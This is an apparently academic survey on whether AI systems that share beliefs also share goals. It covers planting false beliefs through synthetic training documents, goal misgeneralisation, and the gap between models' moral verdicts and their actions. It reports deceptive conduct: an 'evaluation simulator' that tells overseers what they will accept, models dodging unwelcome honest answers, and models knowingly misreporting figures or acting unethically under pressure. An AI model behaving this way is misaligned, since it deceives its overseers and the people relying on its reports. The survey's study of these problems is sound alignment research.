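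Researchers can create a belief in a model, rather than measure an existing one, and see whether the model's behaviour follows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, usually one at a time. For each belief, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the false claim as true. They then trained Llama further on these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

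Researchers trained language models on false claims, then gave them work where the claim mattered but did not come up directly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. Across 24 claims, the trained models consistently used what they had learned, except when a claim was obviously absurd. Models that only received the claim in their instructions did so too. Directly editing the parameters that store a fact mostly failed.

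The trained and instructed models differed when the researchers challenged them. The instructed models often gave up the claim when told to answer from first principles, or when another model argued against it over four turns, while most of the trained models defended it. Acting on a claim is therefore weak evidence of belief, since a model may be following an instruction that it would drop when challenged.

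The trained models were not always consistent either. One that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

In the experiments on cakes and gravity, the training documents stated the belief outright. Wu, Li and colleagues left it unstated in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026). They trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from a character with one of six beliefs about itself: that it was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Fewer than 2% of the reactions contained a word that named the belief.

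The researchers tested the models with 96 situations, each with six possible responses, one for each belief. On kinds of questions the training had not covered, such as why something happened or how to cope with it, the models chose the response that matched the belief they were trained on 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

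Beck's cognitive model, a theory of human psychology that underlies cognitive behavioural therapy, predicts which behaviour each belief affects. Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on other tasks in five sets of models. Models with the "incapable" belief answered "I don't know" more often than models with the "capable" belief, and 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both answered correctly when they had to answer. Two models can therefore know the same facts but respond differently because they hold different beliefs about themselves.

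Only some of the predictions held. In all five sets, models with the "worthless" belief were less likely to state a need of their own. The "unlovable" belief had no clear effect on behaviour, and none of the beliefs changed the models' tendency to conform. Several other behaviours, including confidence and trust, changed with whether a belief was negative or positive, regardless of the specific belief. When the models took on other roles, such as an ordinary assistant, the shift on the questionnaire was 44% to 88% of its original size.

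The six beliefs may also have been less like a person's beliefs than the questionnaire suggests. When Wu and colleagues subtracted one model's preference for each response in a neutral situation, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the shift was therefore a preference for certain kinds of sentence, whatever the situation.

### The same facts in different words

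If a belief governs a model's action, rewording the question without changing the facts should not change the action. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), researchers gave three models medical cases and reworded the description of the patient's values, lightly or heavily. With the reworded descriptions, the models departed from their usual decision in fewer than 9% of trials, statistically indistinguishable from the 3% when the researchers repeated the original prompt. When the researchers reversed the patient's values, the decisions changed far more often. The models' choices followed the patient's values rather than the wording.

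A model can change many of its answers while its accuracy barely moves. *SecJev* (2026) built models for security decisions that kept 95.4% to 98.4% of their answers when the questions were reworded. But on one task with 100 questions, a model with 9 billion parameters changed 23 of its answers, and its accuracy moved by one point because the gains and losses almost cancelled. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on law, medicine, finance and robot simulations, and also found that a high score on each wording did not ensure the same answer across wordings.

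Models are less consistent when the new wording also changes the emphasis. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" contain the same information. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared gain and loss wordings like these in seven models and found that the recommendation moved to a different category in 36.8% of matched cases. With more conversational prompts, the rate was 34.2% overall but varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and GPT-4o mini in 56.5%.

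The type of framing matters too. *Framing Matters* (2026) used plain rewording as a baseline. Telling a story in value-laden language changed decisions in 21 percentage points more cases than rewording did, while making it more vivid added nothing. The size of the effect can also depend on the text. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of the same scenarios, and the difference between gain and loss wording varied across the versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so a study that uses only one version could find a large framing effect or almost none.

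Smolin and Wilder found that such effects largely disappeared in the strongest models, but their prompts stated the threshold or the payoffs, so the right decision followed from the credence alone. A request for advice leaves the model to decide how bad a loss is. When the probabilities are already in the prompt, the model's advice can change because it weighs the outcomes differently, even if its beliefs stay the same.

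### What models say they prefer and what they choose

Actions depend on values as well as beliefs, and a model may not choose in line with the values it states. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its choices in concrete situations.

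The measured difference between a model's stated values and its choices depends on the form of the questions. Most studies make the model pick one of two options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also allowed neutral answers. When models could be neutral about abstract values, the correlation between their stated ranking of those values and their forced choices in concrete situations rose substantially, because weak preferences no longer counted. When models could also be neutral in the concrete situations, many of them answered "depends" or "equal preference" so often that the correlation fell to about zero or below. The models were the same throughout, so these changes came entirely from the method.

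Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that many choices in earlier studies were hypothetical, as when a model is told that it controls a runaway trolley. They therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models were more likely to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting a list, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

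The models also avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues measured this on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players and on which a difference of d points means that the higher-rated option wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Questions with a very unwelcome answer scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, so a model choosing between the two would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. Asking a model whether it values honesty would not reveal this tendency.

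Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger preferences and less often made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. All 20 models faced the same tasks, so the trend comes from capability rather than differences in method. Differences in method also cannot explain why the stronger of Smolin and Wilder's nine models were more predictable. Comparisons between studies are harder to interpret. The maze experiment used one model with 20 billion parameters, and the trust game used three older ones, so neither can show whether a stronger model would have a smaller gap on the same test.

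## Can two systems share their beliefs and pursue different goals?

Two agents that share their beliefs and always act on them can still behave differently if they want different things. Decision theorists combine beliefs and wants in expected utility, which weights the utility of each result by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) u(a, s)

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action a with the highest sum of P(s)u(a, s) over all states s, where P(s) is the agent's credence in state s and u(a, s) is the utility of taking action a in that state.

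### Two agents and a software release

Suppose that two agents decide whether to release a new version of a program. Both believe that the release will succeed with probability p, value success at 10 and value holding back at 0. A failure costs the first agent 10 and the second 40. Their expected utilities for a release are

first agent: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

second agent: 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

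The first agent releases when p exceeds 0.5 and the second when p exceeds 0.8. At p = 0.95 the totals are 9 and 7.5, so both release. At p = 0.3 they are −4 and −25, so both hold back. At p = 0.7 they are 4 and −5, so only the first agent releases.

A developer who tests the agents on 1,000 clear cases, with p below 0.5 or above 0.8, will never see them disagree. A perfect probe would also detect the same belief in both agents. More clear cases would not reveal the difference, but a single case at p = 0.65 would. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in a new setting, the agents would disagree on 30% of cases.

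A change in the stakes can also expose the difference in goals. If a failure costs L and a success is worth G, an agent releases when the probability of success, p, exceeds L/(G + L). Suppose both agents come to value success at 30, while one loses 10 from a failure and the other loses 40. Their thresholds fall to 0.25 and about 0.57. At p = 0.4, where both used to hold back, the first agent now releases and the second still holds back.

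Someone who sees only the decisions can't tell whether two agents differ in belief or in utility. An agent releases when its odds of success, p/(1 − p), exceed L/G, where L is the cost of failure and G is the gain from success. A pessimist with a failure cost of only 10, whose odds of success are always a quarter of the second agent's, would make the same decision as that agent about every release. For example, when the second agent puts success at 80% (odds of 4 to 1), the pessimist puts it at 50% (odds of 1 to 1).

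### Working out beliefs and utilities from choices

Savage's theorem separates beliefs from utilities by using a wider range of choices. For example, an agent could choose between receiving $100 if the release succeeds and receiving $100 if someone draws a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red. The prize is the same either way, so the choice doesn't depend on how much the agent likes money, only on whether it thinks success is more or less likely than 70%. Repeating the choice with different percentages of red balls narrows the range of probabilities the agent could be assigning to success.

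An observer who knows an agent's probabilities can infer its utilities from its choices between different results. Suppose an agent values success at 10 and holding back at 0, and is indifferent between releasing and holding back when its probability of success is 0.8. Its utility for failure, u, must then satisfy 0.8 × 10 + 0.2u = 0, so u is −40.

Savage's theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must rank every possible act, without cycles. When it chooses between two acts, it must also ignore any state in which they have the same result (the sure-thing principle). The probabilities are unique only if the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state in which the agent receives it. An agent might bet that a release will fail only because $100 is worth more to it after a failure, perhaps to pay for repairs. Expected utility depends only on the products P(s)u(a, s), so an observer could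 explain the same choices with either a higher probability of failure or a higher value of money after a failure.

Real systems rarely provide the evidence the theorem needs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a system's behaviour shows only its most preferred action in each situation, not its full ranking, and that most current systems violate the axioms. They add that an observer might be able to fit a utility function and beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, so a good fit doesn't prove that the agent has learned anything about its environment.

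Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour is even harder if the agent may be irrational. In 2018 Armstrong and Mindermann described behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function (what the agent wants) and a planner (how it turns wants into actions). They showed that many pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

An agent that releases software only when it believes the probability of success exceeds 0.8 could have any of several goals. It may gain 10 from a success, lose 40 from a failure, and maximise expected utility. It may gain 10 or lose 10, but weigh losses four times as heavily as gains. Or it may want releases to fail, valuing success at −10 and failure at 40, but always choose the action with the lowest expected utility. These agents would make the same release decisions, so no record of their release decisions, however long,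 could distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The agent that wants failure and always chooses badly is almost as simple to describe as the sensible one, since its description needs only two extra minus signs. An observer therefore has to assume something about how rational the agent is to infer its goals.

This matters when an agent changes. If training stops the second agent from exaggerating its losses, its threshold will fall from 0.8 to 0.5, while the agent that really loses 40 will stay at 0.8. The assumption also matters for measuring whether an agent fails to act on its beliefs, since Okcu and colleagues had to estimate what their maze agent valued before they could call any of its moves a mistake.

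### Why capable agents should have similar beliefs

There is a better reason to expect capable agents to agree in their beliefs, at least about the parts of the world that matter for what they do. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes good decisions even after its environment changes, an observer can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from those decisions. A causal model describes what influences what, and with what probabilities.

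The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, that the best decision depends on what the environment is like, and that the observer knows the agent's utility function. The agent must also respond well to a large family of known changes, such as fixing a variable at some value, and to random mixtures of those changes. If its decisions are optimal, the observer recovers the model exactly, except in rare, finely tuned environments. If they are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

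The proof looks for the mixture at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that the first release agent, whose threshold is 0.5, holds back, and an observer wants to know its p. The observer tells the agent that with probability q someone will repair every fault before the release, which makes success certain, and that otherwise nothing will change. The probability of success is now q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts to release at q = 0.375, then

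0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

and p is 0.2. The calculation only works because the observer knows the threshold. If it were 0.8, the same switch would imply that p is 0.68. An observer who is wrong about the agent's goal will therefore be wrong about its beliefs too.

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that take many steps and change their surroundings as they go. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent receives a goal made of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal in the family. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with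 an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 with 51 subgoals and 0.03 with 501. Two agents that meet the 501-subgoal standard must therefore contain models whose estimates of this probability differ by at most about 0.07, whatever their designs or training data.

The observer gets the estimate by offering a choice between two goals. For example, a robot can try to make a door open on at most k of 100 pushes or on more than k, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. If, as k increases, the robot switches from the second goal to the first at around k = 30, the observer can estimate that the door opens on about 30% of pushes.

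Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent cares only about the next step, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

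Two later papers weaken the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments the agent only partly observes. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of tasks.

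Nayebi also compares two agents that do almost perfectly on the same family of bets and remember nothing that the bets don't require. Their internal states must divide past events into the same groups, though the agents may label the groups differently. This doesn't follow if either agent remembers more than it needs.

Agents that make the same bets can still hold different beliefs. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best even-odds bet is the same on every test but the probabilities differ. An agent that puts an event at 60% and one that puts it at 90% will both bet on it at even odds. A tester can distinguish them by having each agent choose repeatedly between betting on the event and entering a lottery, with a different known chance of winning each time. As with the software releases, the agents differ only in close cases, here when the lottery's chance of winning is between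 60% and 90%. If there are K lotteries with evenly spaced chances and an agent always makes the best choice, the share of choices in which it prefers the event estimates its probability with an average squared error of at most 1/(4K²). The typical error is therefore at most 0.5 with one lottery and 0.05 with ten.

Sharing beliefs doesn't make agents' goals converge. Richens and Everitt also proved the reverse of their theorem, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best decisions for any utility function over the variables in the model. So an agent that wants a release to succeed and an agent that wants to sabotage it can use the same model. Each agent in the 2025 theorem takes its goal as an input and must use the same knowledge to pursue whichever goal it receives.

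Different goals can even lead to different beliefs. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. An agent whose utility depends only on sales may learn nothing about how a release affects users' privacy, unless privacy affects sales. Two capable agents with different goals might agree about sales but disagree about privacy, and a test of their beliefs about sales would not reveal the disagreement.

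### Goals that training cannot tell apart

If goals don't follow from beliefs, they have to come from training, but training often fits more than one goal. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are optimal for both in every training setting. Training on clear cases alone is ambiguous between the two release agents' utility functions, since releasing above 0.8 and holding back below 0.5 is optimal under both.

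Ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent does as well as possible at the training goal during training, but in a new setting competently pursues another goal and does very badly at the original one. For example, a robot might walk steadily to the wrong building. This differs from a loss of skill, such as when a robot falls over on ice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent with correct beliefs can still misgeneralise. Suppose that training rewards a utility function U but is ambiguous between U and another utility function, V, meaning that any behaviour that is optimal for V in a training setting is also optimal for U there. An agent that understands the environment correctly and pursues V everywhere will then behave optimally for U in every training setting. A training procedure that might return any agent with optimal behaviour in training might return this one.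 If there is a new setting in which everything that is best for V is very bad for U, the agent will misgeneralise there.

Their theorem that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest program rests on the same argument. Suppose an agent labels pieces of code "correct" or "faulty", and human engineers check its labels. If the engineers never make a mistake on the training code, training fits both the goal of giving the true label and the goal of giving the engineers' label. When code has a fault too subtle for the engineers to find, the honest agent labels it "faulty", and the other agent, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, labels it "correct".

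Both agents can have the same beliefs. The simulator knows that the code is faulty and that the engineers will miss the fault. Its answer differs from the honest agent's only because it has a different goal, so better knowledge of programming would not make it honest.

The problem is worse if the engineers make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose they always mark code with a certain kind of timing fault as correct. Calling such code correct then earns the reward, so every agent that does as well as possible in training will do it, even though a capable agent will know that the code is faulty. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because an agent can't learn to predict them.

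Economists have methods for getting people to reveal private information honestly. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues explain why this doesn't solve the problem of getting honest answers from a trained agent. In an auction, the bidders' wants are taken as given and the winner actually receives the object, whereas training shapes what the agent wants, and the agent then has to stay honest in use, when nobody rewards its answers.

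The theorem applies to training procedures that, for all the developers know, could return any of the agents that do equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to return each one. They assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning. Without that assumption, even defining an honest answer would be hard.

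### Experiments on goal misgeneralisation

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In every training level, getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward.

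The CoinRun experiments showed that an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. They didn't show which goal a given course of training will produce. Brown and Young (2026) studied that question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through mazes on an 8-by-8 grid to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it.

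Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, from three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent further on one of eight objects, which gave 96 more agents, each trained on two goals in turn. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps. They then put every agent in mazes that held two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 test objects, some with a new colour or shape, made 276 possible pairs, and each agent tried each pair in 100 mazes.

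During training, these agents had never had to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object an Elo score for each agent, on a scale where the probability of preferring object A to object B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Scores estimated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects that were never compared in training.

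Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. After the second stage of training, agents also kept some of the values from the first, even for features that the second goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature less than it would have otherwise.

To explain this, Brown and Young summarise each agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and assume that training raises the numbers for the current goal until their total is high enough. In a simplified version, suppose the total has to reach 2 and training raises colour and shape equally. An agent trained only on a red ring ends with 1 for red and 1 for ring. An agent trained first on a red cross starts on the red ring with 1 for red and 1 for cross. Because red is already at 1, training adds only 0.5 each to red and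 ring, and the agent ends with 1.5 for red, 0.5 for ring and 1 for cross.

Both agents value a red ring at 2, so they behave the same in mazes that contain only a red ring. But the first values a red cross at 1 and the second at 2.5. In a maze with both objects, the first agent prefers the ring about 73% of the time, and the second prefers the cross, its original goal, about 62% of the time.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and one feature to be partly mistaken for another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second object in the maze that earned nothing, using the same 57 constants for every agent. When they fitted the constants only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that included only the last goal did worse. A version that included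 both goals but left out their order did almost as well as the full model, so which goals the agents had trained on mattered much more than the order.

### Can richer training settle the goal?

One reply to the impossibility theorem is that developers can train on more varied situations. Each new situation rules out the goals that would lead an agent to act differently there from how it was trained to act. Feedback on release decisions at p = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 would determine an agent's threshold to within 0.1. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much less likely to ignore the coin if even a small share of the training levels had it somewhere else. Richens and colleagues cite a similar result, that an observer who knows the environment can fully determine an agent's reward function only by seeing it behave optimally in several environments.

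This reply works best when developers know the rival goals and can judge the answers. Moving a coin during training is easy once someone has thought of doing so, but developers can't reward the right label for code whose faults they can't find. Friedl and colleagues' theorem requires only one setting outside training in which the evaluators are wrong, so more training on code that developers understand would not guarantee that training produces the honest agent.

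Another reply is that every real training method has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some solutions rather than others that do equally well. This bias may rule out many of the goals that the theorem allows. Brown and Young's results partly support this. They could predict their agents' preferences from a few numbers, which would have been impossible if training had picked goals at random from those that fit.

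Inductive bias can make an agent's goal predictable without making it the one its designer intended. If a designer wants an agent to look for red things and rewards it for reaching red crosses, a bias towards shape will reliably produce an agent that looks for crosses. Inductive bias is therefore a better reason to expect that two systems with the same training share a goal than that either has the goal its designers wanted. It is a weaker reason to expect a shared goal when the systems have different designs or training histories. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of image network they used, and an agent's first goal still had effects after it learned another.

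Developers may also be able to limit the damage without identifying the goal. According to Friedl and colleagues, Bellot and others have derived bounds on how an agent will behave in new settings, but only for goals that remain statistically correlated with the training goal in those settings. The bounds would not cover an agent that learned "go to the right" instead of "get the coin", because the two goals stop being correlated once the coin can be anywhere.

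It is also unclear how often identical training produces different goals. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, with a single random seed. In Li and colleagues' bracket experiments, changing only the seed sometimes changed the rule a model followed.

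## Do language models that give the same verdicts take the same actions?

Two systems can behave identically in training and still end up with different goals. Language models from different developers are a practical case. They often give the same verdict on a moral question, but researchers know much less about whether they would also act alike.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the judgements of people and language models on 500 short moral cases. Three people and seven models judged each case. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which the researchers call frontier models, meaning among the most advanced. The cases covered five areas of morality, and in three of these, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list that included harm, dishonesty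 and breaking a promise.

Each frontier model agreed with the majority of people on 88% or 89% of cases. Two frontier models gave the same verdict 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for two people. Their reasons matched less often:

| Reasons compared | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday moral verdicts | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
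| Principles behind verdicts about duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

In the first two rows, people and models could choose several principles, and the score is the number that both chose divided by the number that either chose. The other two rows give the share of single choices that matched. The last column includes the four smaller models.

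The frontier models' reasons were more similar to one another's than to people's. But they overlapped with people's reasons only a little less than different people's reasons overlapped, so much of the difference between models and people is ordinary variety in moral thinking.

The kinds of reason that people and models preferred are clearer evidence of a difference. In one case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay a toll because he stole the car. All three people and every model rejected this excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), and the frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

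These reasons lead to different verdicts if the case changes. Suppose the driver says he doesn't have to pay because he borrowed the car from his sister. The excuse is still irrelevant, but nothing about it is morally wrong. A system that rejects irrelevant excuses would reject this one too, while a system that objected only to the theft would have no reason to.

More generally, suppose that one system condemns an act if it causes harm (H) and another if it breaks a promise (B). They disagree whenever exactly one of these is true, so their disagreement rate is

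D = P(H) + P(B) − 2P(H and B)

If every harmful act in a test also breaks a promise, and every broken promise does harm, D is zero. If 40% of new cases involve harm, 30% involve a broken promise and 20% involve both, D is 30%, because 20% involve only harm and 10% involve only a broken promise.

This argument assumes that the stated reasons produce the verdicts. Machidon and colleagues did not test that, and they warn that a model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) supports this warning. Madur gave five models from different developers 100 moral scenarios, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Reasoning changed a model's verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, but changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis in 9% to 19%.

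Madur also found that, when the five models answered without reasoning first, they all gave the same verdict in 79 of the 100 scenarios. The other 21 were mostly cases that philosophers also dispute, and pairs of models agreed on those 54% of the time on average. Average agreement between two models was about 90% across all the scenarios, but it would have been about 77% if half had been like these 21. A high rate of shared verdicts may show mainly that the test contains few hard cases.

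A verdict also doesn't show how wrong a model considers an act. Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate 116 acts from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong" (*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*). Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings, and ratings differed most between developers on disloyalty. If one model rates a disloyal act 1 and another rates it 3, both call it wrong, but only the second might give up something to avoid it.

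### What happens when written rules conflict

Developers write rules partly to make their models' behaviour predictable. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests to which these rules give no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three models then wrote requests in which serving one value would mean compromising the other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. The models also rewrote requests so that the user clearly favoured one of the two values, which brought the total to more than 410,000.

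Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and then placed each model's actual response on this scale. If r_i is model i's score for a value, the disagreement on request x is

D(x) = max over the two values of SD(r_1, …, r_12)

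where SD is the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Six responses at 6 and six at 3 would give exactly 1.5, and no set of scores can reach that level unless at least two models are 3 points apart.

In a test of twelve models on 300,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers designed the requests to cause conflict, so these figures do not estimate disagreement in ordinary use. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so at least one pair will often disagree. Claude 4 Opus scored the responses and was also one of the twelve models.

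Zhang and colleagues then checked the five OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. All five models broke the rules on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. In some of these requests, two rules conflict. For example, if someone asks for information that has both dangerous and legitimate uses, answering may break the safety rules and refusing may break the rule to assume good intentions.

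In other cases, the rules were too general to distinguish between very different responses. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The checks rated all the responses as compliant, so models can follow the same rules and still give users very different help.

The checks were also imperfect. Three models from different developers judged whether each response followed the rules, and any two agreed only 68% to 77% of the time. They disagreed, for example, about a science curriculum that left out evolution at a parent's request. One found no false statement in it, while another judged that leaving out a well-established theory made it less accurate.

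### Models that judge alike but act differently

Zhang and colleagues compared what models did when users asked for help, but did not ask the models whether helping was right. A model's actions can differ from its verdicts. In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, GPT-5 consistently condemned morally questionable acts, yet often helped users who asked for assistance with them.

An agent under pressure may also do what it considers wrong. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues placed models from several developers in simulated companies and gave them conflicting goals. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that frontier models sometimes acknowledged in their reasoning that an action was unethical and then took it. Two models with the same rate of harmful action in such tests may still act differently, since they could cause harm in different situations.

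Reblitz-Richardson drew on these tests for a more controlled experiment. In one scenario, Dana, a hospital administrator, must report the average emergency room wait, which was 38 minutes. The hospital gets a bonus if the reported figure is below 30, and three jobs, including Dana's, depend on that bonus. In separate conversations, a model judged what Dana should do and chose an action as Dana, from the same list of options. OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should report 38 minutes, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

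Each scenario had a twin that left out the pressure. The effect of pressure on a model is then

E = (acting − judging) under pressure − (acting − judging) without pressure

where "acting" and "judging" are the probabilities that the model gives to the rule-breaking option in each role. Over 586 scenarios, E was 2.8 percentage points for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.8 for OLMo-3. It was not detectably above zero for Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which answered without its usual reasoning. These effects are small, but a direct order to break the rule raised every model's figure by at least 50 points, so the method could register large changes.

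Tulu 3 and Meta's model started from the same pretrained Llama parameters and differ only in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even so, E differed between them by 2.7 points. Ai2 and Meta used different data and methods, so it is unknown which part of post-training caused the difference.

The two models that gave in to pressure did not tend to do so in the same scenarios. Llama-3.1 was noticeably drawn to the rule-breaking option in 118 scenarios, and OLMo-3 was also drawn to it in only 23 of those. That is about the overlap expected by chance, since OLMo-3 was drawn to that option in about a fifth of all scenarios.

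In nearly all these scenarios, following the rule was also the less harmful choice, so avoiding harm and following rules led to the same action. Reblitz-Richardson then had Claude and GPT models write scenarios where the two lead to different actions, and kept the 264 in which two AI raters agreed that following the rule was more likely to harm others than breaking it. An agent can follow a rule that requires approval and let someone who isn't there suffer a loss, break the rule openly and prevent the loss, or contact the person who gives approval, which follows the rule but takes too long.

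Reasoning about what was at stake made three models less likely to break the rule in both the original and the new scenarios, but in the new ones the models differed in what they did instead. OLMo-3's probability of following the rule rose by 12 points. Llama-3.1's fell slightly, while its probability of contacting the approver rose by 7 points. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the loss in 54% of scenarios without reasoning and in 25% after reasoning. In 42 of the 44 cases where it switched directly between breaking and following the rule, it switched to following it. The new scenarios all concern one type of rule, so the models might behave differently with other types.

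### Comparing the same models on both

No published study seems to measure how much the same pairs of models agree in their verdicts and in their actions on the same cases. One reason may be that most evaluations test whether models match human judgements, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found when they reviewed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence, and then 15,000 multiple-choice questions about real dilemmas that people had posted online. Each option expressed a different value. For nearly every pair of models, the questionnaire scores for the ten values had a correlation above 0.85. The rates at which the models chose each value in the dilemmas had correlations of 0.99 to 1.00.

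On this measure, the models agreed more in their choices than in the values they claimed. But a profile records only how often a model chose each value, so two models with identical profiles can still answer individual questions differently. Suppose every question offers the same four values, and two models each choose them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If the models choose independently, they will pick the same option on only 30% of questions (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The models' average profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average profile of 47 people, although individual people differed widely. This suggests that the profiles partly reflect which options sounded sensible to most readers.

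A model's claimed values also correlated only weakly with the values reflected in its choices, at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for people. Those choices were about someone else's dilemma, which makes them closer to advice than to action.

Reblitz-Richardson describes a closer match, a 2025 report by George Strakhov that lists the model Claude as its co-author. Nine models faced the same dilemmas in two forms, once as a question and once as a situation in which they could act with software tools. A model's choice differed between the two forms in 47.6% of 351 comparisons. Some of these differences are probably sampling noise, because each model answered only once in each form. The report also compares each model with itself, not with other models.

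### Prompts, tests and safety training

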